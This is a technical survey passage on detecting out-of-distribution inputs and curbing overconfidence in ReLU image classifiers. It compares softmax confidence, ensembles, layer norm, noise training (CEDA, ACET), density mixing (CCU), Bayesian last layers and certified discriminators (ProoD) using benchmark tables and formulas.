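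Pearce and colleagues also looked among valid images for inputs classified with high confidence. They fed more than 100 million random black-and-white patterns of 9 × 9 pixels to a network trained on shrunken digits. The patterns with the highest confidence contained noisy traces of the predicted digits. This supports the idea of filtering, but it doesn't show how much of the noise gets high confidence.

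### How well it works on benchmarks

Pearce and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on each of five datasets and tested it on the other four. Scoring images by their top probability gave an average AUROC of 0.877, and scoring them by entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread across the classes, gave 0.884. They then fitted a probability density to the training features and scored images by how improbable their features were, which raised the average to 0.926.

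To diagnose the failures, they compared the density score with the entropy score. On average, they attribute 4.2 percentage points of the entropy score's shortfall from a perfect AUROC to confident extrapolation and ambiguous training classes, and 7.4 points to unfamiliar images whose features overlap with familiar ones. The split varied widely between datasets. For CIFAR-100, overlap accounted for 17.5 points and the other two causes for 2.0, while for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, overlap accounted for 1.5 points and the other two for 9.7. The diagnosis assumes that the density estimate is accurate, since it counts everything the estimate misses as overlap.

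Networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned did much better, averaging 0.990 for the top probability. Their five datasets were easy to tell apart, covering satellite images, cancer, pets, flowers and beans.

Recent benchmarks include harder cases. For networks trained on ImageNet, *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that softmax confidence had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.88 on five unfamiliar datasets, with a mean of 0.816. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 57% of the unfamiliar ones. Although the AUROC is well above chance, that error rate is high for a system that relies on confidence to decide when to call a human.

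The signal also doesn't reliably strengthen as images become more different from the training data. In the CIFAR-100 results in *RankOOD* (2025), softmax confidence scored an average of 0.803 on two similar photograph datasets and 0.778 on four datasets that the benchmark labels as far, including handwritten digits and textures. Scores vary even more among networks trained on one narrow kind of image. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports 0.98 for a network trained on colon images but 0.56, barely above chance, for one trained on rocks.

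Distance in feature space is not always a better signal than softmax confidence. The Mahalanobis detector reached 0.78 on the rock network, but its mean on the ImageNet benchmark was only 0.667, far below softmax's. Some published gains over softmax may also be inflated. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) fitted a linear detector to CIFAR-100 features using some unfamiliar images. It reached 0.945 on other images from the same unfamiliar dataset, but only 0.747 when the unfamiliar images used for fitting came from other datasets, because it had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. A distance score that needed no unfamiliar images reached 0.808.

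### Confident noise within the valid range

Hein and colleagues tested their theorem on normally trained networks by multiplying images of uniform noise by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. They then reduced every pixel value above 1 to 1, the maximum valid value, and counted how many images still got a confidence above 95%.

| Training data | Median scaling factor | Above 95% after projection |
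|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

So the bounded range of pixels does not keep confidence low. The share of pixel values that hit the maximum rises from a third at a factor of 1.5 to about 96% at 28.1, where the image is almost white with a few darker specks.

The result is compatible with the benchmark scores because AUROC measures how confidence ranks typical images from chosen datasets, whereas the scaling experiment is a search for a confidently classified version of each noise image. The search varies only one number, which amounts to turning up the brightness, yet it succeeds almost every time. A designer who expects only ordinary photographs from other sources can expect softmax confidence to catch some of them, but has much less reason to trust it if the system must also handle faulty sensors or deliberate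 manipulation.

### Ensembles and other measures of uncertainty

Unlike pixel values, many inputs have no fixed range. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) considered hospital systems that predict complications from tables of patient data. They studied what happens when one feature grows without limit while the others stay the same. A misplaced decimal point could cause a smaller change of this kind. As the feature grows, a ReLU network's predictions converge to fixed probabilities, provided that the V of the final region contains no zeros. If the growing feature also has a different weight for every class, the confidence tends to 1.

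Ulmer and Cinà extend the convergence result to ensembles, which combine several networks, and to Monte Carlo dropout, which combines several runs of one network with random units switched off. Far enough from the training data, each member's prediction stops changing, so any measure computed from those predictions does too. They prove this for the top probability, the variance across members, the entropy of the average prediction, and mutual information, which measures how much the members disagree.

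A fixed uncertainty can still be high. Suppose that five networks each become certain far from the data, three of class A and two of class B. Their average prediction is 60% A and 40% B, and the disagreement is a sign that something is wrong. If all five choose A, all four measures indicate complete certainty. An ensemble therefore helps only if its members extrapolate differently, and the theorem does not guarantee that they do.

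In Ulmer and Cinà's experiments on a synthetic two-dimensional dataset, single networks, dropout and ordinary ensembles produced large regions of constant uncertainty. These regions were less apparent for an ensemble trained to keep its members diverse. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reports that ensembles gave confident wrong answers to distant queries on a synthetic wave pattern. But a model that had recovered the exact rule could answer 56.3% of those queries, while distance-based measures flagged the same queries as the most uncertain. When the pattern continues beyond the training data, rejecting distant inputs therefore means rejecting some that a model could answer.

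### Which current networks the theorem covers

Many newer networks use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to it. Rocha and colleagues trained 15 small GELU networks to fit x² and found that 14 grew without limit in both directions. A single GELU unit grows in one direction and flattens to zero in the other, but these networks grew in both because some units had positive input weights and others negative. The networks had one input, predicted a number rather than a class, and used no normalisation layers. The result suggests that GELU logits can grow much as ReLU logits do, but does not prove this for large classifiers.

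Sigmoid units limit the logits, because each unit's output stays between 0 and 1, but the limit may still be far too high to prevent overconfidence. A sigmoid network that Rocha and colleagues fitted to x² levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A logit gap of 20 between two classes would give a confidence of 99.9999998%.

After training, batch normalisation multiplies and shifts each unit's input by fixed numbers, so a ReLU network that uses it is still piecewise affine and the theorem still applies. Layer norm, which is standard in transformers, instead uses the mean and standard deviation of a layer's values for each input. It subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so making all the values ten times larger does not change the output.

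*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one layer norm anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully connected network keeps its expected output bounded after training, no matter how far the input is from the training data. Without a layer norm, some training sets make the output grow without limit. Experiments on small networks agreed with this. The guarantee depends on how gradient descent trains such networks, since no single bound covers every parameter setting that fits the data equally well. It also applies to networks trained to predict numbers with a squared error, and Ziomek and colleagues note that a bounded prediction can still be wrong.

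If a classifier has layer norm directly before its last layer, the logit gap is at most √n times the length of w_k − w_j, plus the difference between the constants, because a normalised vector of n values always has length √n. With 1,000 features, a weight difference of length 0.5 and equal constants, the gap can reach 15.8, and with two classes the confidence can exceed 99.9999%. Layer norm stops confidence from tending to exactly 1, but the remaining difference from 1 may be too small to matter.

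There is some evidence that layer norm restrains confidence in practice. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that GPT-2 language models became clearly overconfident when it was removed. The models were tested on ordinary text, so this is only weak evidence about distant inputs. Rocha and colleagues also cite experiments by Katie Kang and colleagues, in which networks with high-dimensional inputs tended towards a constant prediction as the inputs became less familiar. For a classifier trained on equally common classes, the best constant prediction gives every class the same probability, which is the behaviour a designer would want. This tendency appeared across eight datasets, but it isn't guaranteed for any particular input.

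Layer norm also removes the guarantee that an RBF rule rejects distant inputs. That argument relied on the features moving infinitely far from the training data, which normalised features cannot do. If layer norm acts directly on the pixels, an image and a copy ten times brighter produce identical features, so no rule applied to those features can accept one and reject the other.

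## The case for changing the model so that confidence falls with distance

Hein and colleagues concluded that only a different architecture can stop a ReLU network's confidence from approaching 1 far from the training data. Because image pixels have a limited range, they also proposed a change to training that lowers confidence within that range. Later work, mostly from the same group at the University of Tübingen, changes how the model computes its probabilities and proves how confidence behaves at any distance.

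### Training on noise

Confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) adds noise images to the training data and penalises the network for classifying them confidently. Hein and colleagues made the noise by drawing pixels at random or by shuffling the pixels of training images. They then blurred it and stretched its contrast, to give it some of the smoothness of real pictures. The loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\max_k \log p_k(Z)\Big]$$

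The first term is the usual cross-entropy on N labelled images. The second term is the average log confidence on noise images Z, and it is lowest when every class gets a probability of 1/K. With λ = 1, half of each training batch is noise.

CEDA lowers confidence only at the noise images it happens to sample. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) looks for the most confident point near each noise image and lowers confidence there:

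$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\max_{\lVert u-Z\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \max_k \log p_k(u)\Big]$$

With ε = 0.3, each pixel can move by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The training procedure searches for u with 40 gradient steps. The test uses 200 steps, and the resulting images are called adversarial noise. These are the mean confidences of three networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Test images | Normal training | CEDA | ACET |
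|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classroom photographs | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |

Accuracy did not fall with either method. The test error was 8.87% for both normal training and CEDA, and 8.44% for ACET. But after CEDA, as after Nguyen and colleagues' retraining on fooling images, the model was still confident on some inputs close to the ones it had trained on, a problem that ACET fixed. Neither method made much difference to confidence on CIFAR-100 or classroom photographs, which look much more like the training images than noise does.

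ACET also leaves the architecture unchanged, so the ReLU theorem still applies. When Hein and colleagues repeated their scaling experiment with ACET, the median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. After the pixels were clipped to valid values, confidence still exceeded 95% for only 3.4% of the images on CIFAR-10, but for 50.2% on SVHN.

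### Mixing softmax with a uniform prediction

A guarantee at every distance requires something that overrides the softmax when the input is far away. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, do this with a method they call certified certain uncertainty (CCU). It estimates two probability densities, q_in for familiar inputs and q_out for unfamiliar ones, and uses them to mix the softmax probability s_k with a uniform prediction:

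$$p_k(x) = \frac{q_{in}(x)\, s_k(x) + q_{out}(x)/K}{q_{in}(x) + q_{out}(x)}$$

This version treats familiar and unfamiliar inputs as equally common, as in their experiments. The output is close to the ordinary softmax where q_in is much larger than q_out, and about 1/K for every class where q_out is much larger. The mixing changes the confidence but never which class ranks first.

Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians, and every Gaussian in q_out must be wider than every Gaussian in q_in. Suppose each mixture has just one Gaussian, both with the same centre, and their widths are σ and θ. At distance d from the centre, the ratio of the densities is

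$$\frac{q_{in}}{q_{out}} = C \exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}-\frac{1}{\theta^2}\right)\right)$$

where C is a constant. If θ is larger than σ, the exponent is negative and the ratio falls to zero. Both densities vanish far away, but the narrow one vanishes much faster. Moving the centres apart adds a term that grows only in proportion to d, which the squared term eventually outweighs.

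In one dimension, with σ = 1, θ = 2 and ten classes, C is 2. Even if the softmax is completely certain everywhere, the final confidence is 70% at the centre, 38% at a distance of 2 and 10.4% at a distance of 4. The confidence at the centre is low only because the example has one dimension; in ten dimensions, C is 1,024 and the confidence there is 99.9%.

The same formula limits confidence throughout a ball around an input, because the distance to each Gaussian can change by only a limited amount within the ball. Meinke and Hein took 200 uniform noise images for each of five datasets and found the largest ball around each image in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 1.1/K, or 11% with ten classes. None of the balls contained a training or test image. They then searched each ball for an input that a model would classify more confidently than a typical familiar image. The search always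 succeeded against the normally trained network and against a Mahalanobis detector, one of the distance rules that work in feature space, but never against CCU.

CCU's 0% follows from its proof, which covers the regions tested. ACET came close when its training started from varied photographs, with the attacker succeeding at most 3.5% of the time. A version trained on uniform noise, which is closer to the original method, failed on 64.5% to 96.5% of the images for the three colour datasets. The balls in this test have a different shape from the neighbourhoods searched during ACET's training, so protection in one kind of neighbourhood did not carry over to another.

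The density model was less useful for realistic images. For a CIFAR-10 network shown CIFAR-100 images, CCU's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.873 for normal training. But outlier exposure, which trains the network to give uniform predictions on a large collection of unrelated photographs, reached 0.953 using the same collection as CCU. CCU also gave 5.3% of CIFAR-10 test images a confidence below 11%.

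CCU's main weakness is unfamiliar inputs near the data. There q_in dominates, so the output is close to the ordinary softmax, whose confidence an attacker can raise. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) changed each pixel of CIFAR-100 images by at most 0.01, which is hardly visible. CCU's AUROC fell from 0.930 to 0.233, and its guaranteed minimum was zero.

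### Treating the weights as uncertain

Normal training produces one set of weights, although many others would fit the data about as well. Bayesian methods average the predictions of many such sets. These predictions agree near the training data but can disagree far from it, so averaging them should lower confidence there.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, prove that replacing only the last layer's weights with a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained values is enough to keep confidence below 1 in two-class problems. In their experiments, they set the spread from the curvature of the loss, which takes no retraining. A weight that can change a lot without hurting the fit gets a wide distribution.

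The logit now has a mean m and a variance v, and a standard approximation gives the confidence as

$$\text{confidence} \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-|z|}}, \qquad z = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}$$

Far along a ray, a ReLU network's features grow in proportion to the distance t. The mean therefore grows like t and the variance like t², so the standard deviation also grows like t. The numerator and denominator of z then grow at the same rate, and z approaches a constant. The theorem guarantees that confidence tends to a limit below 1, but that limit can be too high to be useful. If the mean is t and the variance is t², the limit is 0.83. If the variance is only 0.1t², it is 0.994.

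A Gaussian over the weights has an advantage over the small ensembles that Ulmer and Cinà studied. The members of such an ensemble may all extrapolate to the same class, but a Gaussian with some spread in every direction always includes weights that predict different classes.

In two-class tests, Kristiadi and colleagues multiplied noise images by 100. Changing the model lowered its confidence on these images from 98.9% to 50.6% for a pair of CIFAR-10 classes and from 100% to 67.5% for a pair of MNIST digits. But it also lowered confidence on familiar images, from 96.3% to 76.4% for CIFAR-10 and from 99.9% to 79.4% for MNIST.

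The theorem does not cover more than two classes, and results with more classes were uneven. For noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method cut confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% on CIFAR-10, but only from 100% to 99.9% on MNIST. Treating all the layers as uncertain lowered the MNIST figure to 55.6%, but this is slow for large networks. Classifying the CIFAR-10 test set took 151 seconds, compared with 1.7 seconds for the last-layer method.

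### Making the variance grow faster

The limit stays above 50% because the variance grows only as fast as the square of the mean. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, add a zero-mean random function to each logit, which makes the variance grow like t³. They build this function from infinitely many ReLU units with random weights, spaced evenly outwards from the data.

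A unit that switches on at position c outputs t − c once t passes c, so it contributes a variance proportional to (t − c)². Moving outwards makes each active unit's contribution larger and also switches on more units. The total is

$$\int_0^t (t-c)^2\,dc = \frac{t^3}{3}$$

The standard deviation then grows like t^1.5, faster than the mean, so z falls to zero and the confidence to 50%. In this example the mean logit is t, and the last column adds a cubic variance of 0.01t³:

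| Distance t | Ordinary network | Variance 0.1t² | Variance 0.1t² + 0.01t³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.727 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.989 | 0.966 |
| 100 | about 1 | 0.994 | 0.821 |
| 1,000 | about 1 | 0.994 | 0.623 |
| 10,000 | about 1 | 0.994 | 0.540 |

Confidence can still rise before it falls, and it falls slowly because z shrinks only like 1/√t. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that confidence tends to 1/K for any number of classes K, given two standard approximations. They treat the network as linear in its weights and use a multi-class version of the formula for z.

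The extra variance is tiny near the training data, so it preserves the network's predictions there but barely affects unfamiliar images nearby. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore add the same kind of variance in the hidden layers, where an image may be far from the training data even if its pixels are not. They set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images and measured the share of unfamiliar ones it also accepted, averaged over five datasets. Added to the last-layer Bayesian method, the extension cut this share from 24.8% to 3.6% for MNIST, from 29.8% to 24.2% for CIFAR-10 and from 69.5% to 63.0% for CIFAR-100. For these results, they tuned the variance on noise images, which made calibration on familiar images slightly worse.

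### A certified discriminator

None of these guarantees covers a photograph that someone has altered slightly to raise the network's confidence. Bitterwolf and colleagues addressed this with interval bound propagation, which calculates how far a network's output can move when every pixel varies within a small range. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Passing such intervals through every layer gives a guaranteed upper limit on confidence, which training can lower.

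A digit classifier designed so that confidence falls with distance had a mean confidence of 98.4% on digits and 27.1% on handwritten letters, although it had never seen letters labelled as such. A normally trained network averaged 91.5% on the letters. But the limits become loose in deep networks, so the method needs fairly shallow ones, which are less accurate on harder tasks.

ProoD, from Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoids this cost by separating the two jobs. A small network, the discriminator, estimates the probability q(x) that an input is familiar, and any classifier can supply the softmax probabilities s_k:

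$$p_k(x) = q(x)\,s_k(x) + \frac{1-q(x)}{K}$$

Since s_k is at most 1, the confidence is at most q + (1 − q)/K. If interval bounds show that q stays below 0.2 around an image, a ten-class model's confidence there cannot exceed 28%, however badly an attacker fools the classifier. This limit holds for any classifier, so only the discriminator has to be small enough to certify.

The far-away limit comes from a restriction on the discriminator's last layer, whose weights must all be negative. That layer receives the outputs h_i of ReLU units, which are never negative, so the discriminator's logit is

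$$g(x) = b - \sum_i |w_i|\,h_i(x), \qquad q(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g(x)}}$$

Activity in any of these units can only make an input look less familiar. Far along a ray, each h_i either stays constant or grows, because a steady decrease would eventually make it negative. If at least one grows, g goes to −∞, q goes to 0 and the confidence goes to 1/K, whereas the same linear growth makes an ordinary ReLU network's confidence go to 1. With b = 3 and a single unit of weight −0.5, q is 0.95 when the unit's output is 0, 0.12 when it is 10 and 0.0009 when it is 20.

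The proof fails in any direction where no unit grows. Meinke and colleagues used gradient ascent to search for such directions, and q fell to zero in all 100 they examined.

The classifier lost almost no accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it scored 94.99%, compared with 95.01% for normal training, and on CIFAR-100 77.16% compared with 77.38%. The guarantees for altered images are much weaker than the ordinary detection scores. In this table, the guaranteed AUROC is a lower limit that holds when an attacker may change every pixel of every unfamiliar image by up to 0.01:

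| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.898 | 0.461 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.983 | 0.533 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.766 | 0.173 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.915 | 0.197 |
| ImageNet animals | Flowers | 0.969 | 0.575 |
| ImageNet animals | Aircraft | 0.998 | 0.674 |

A guaranteed AUROC near or below 0.5 is too weak to rely on under attack, but it is still far higher than the AUROC of outlier exposure, which fell below 0.03 in every attack on the CIFAR-10 network. The guarantees are also tight, since actual attacks brought ProoD's AUROC to within 0.014 of the guaranteed value. However, Meinke and colleagues found that with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, neither ProoD nor any other current method could guarantee a useful limit on the share of altered images accepted.

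Their attacks also show why a proof is worth having. They retrained ACET on photographs for CIFAR-10. Gradients can vanish where confidence is flat, so they attacked the model with several methods from different starting points. Under these attacks, its AUROC on SVHN fell from 0.993 to 0.046.

### Comparing the methods

*Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these methods with a new one. Like CEDA, the new method trains the network to give uniform predictions on artificial images, but it tries to place those images between the classes. It compresses the training images into short codes and computes an optimal transport map, which assigns random points to these codes while moving them as little as possible overall. When neighbouring points go to very different codes, the method blends those codes and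 turns the blends into ambiguous images for training.

These are the test errors and mean confidences for networks trained on CIFAR-10. "CCU, noise" and "CCU, photographs" differ in the unfamiliar images used for training.

| Method | Test error | CIFAR-100 images | SVHN images | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 5.8% | 86.0% | 84.2% | 98.9% |
| CEDA | 8.6% | 80.2% | 71.6% | 43.0% |
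| ACET | 6.9% | 82.4% | 82.2% | 10.0% |
| CCU, noise | 5.9% | 76.0% | 72.5% | 10.0% |
| CCU, photographs | 5.6% | 81.5% | 76.5% | 10.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 6.8% | 80.9% | 55.8% | 91.2% |
| Optimal transport | 7.5% | 64.8% | 13.2% | 26.4% |

ACET and CCU reach the 10% minimum confidence on adversarial noise but stay more than 70% confident on real images from other datasets. The optimal transport method does much better on those images but worse on the noise. Results also vary between studies. ACET's confidence on SVHN is 82% here but was 26% in Hein and colleagues' experiments.

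With CIFAR-100 as the training data, the optimal transport method cut confidence on SVHN from 48.3% to 9.3%. However, it raised confidence on CIFAR-10 images from 56.3% to 61.9% and increased the test error from 23.0% to 27.7%. CCU trained with noise had low confidence, but its test error was 50.7%.

The differences shrank on ImageNet, where Tang and colleagues used a ResNet-50. CEDA and ACET changed mean confidence on five unfamiliar datasets by about one percentage point or less. The optimal transport method lowered it by 3 to 9 points, but a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images still accepted 49% to 68% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 53% to 72% for normal training. The method also reduced accuracy on familiar images from 76.1% to 73.6% while raising mean confidence on them from 79.7% to 88.9%. The resulting 15-point gap between confidence and accuracy is inconsistent with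 the 2.7-point calibration error that Tang and colleagues report, since calibration error cannot be smaller than that gap.

The study leaves out ProoD and the Bayesian methods, and its ImageNet test also leaves out CCU. The proofs behind CCU and ProoD are better suited to newer and larger classifiers because they would hold for any architecture, including a transformer, while the Bayesian proofs assume a ReLU network. But CCU or ProoD would only be useful on a large model if CCU's density estimates or ProoD's small discriminator could recognise the much wider range of images that such a model handles.
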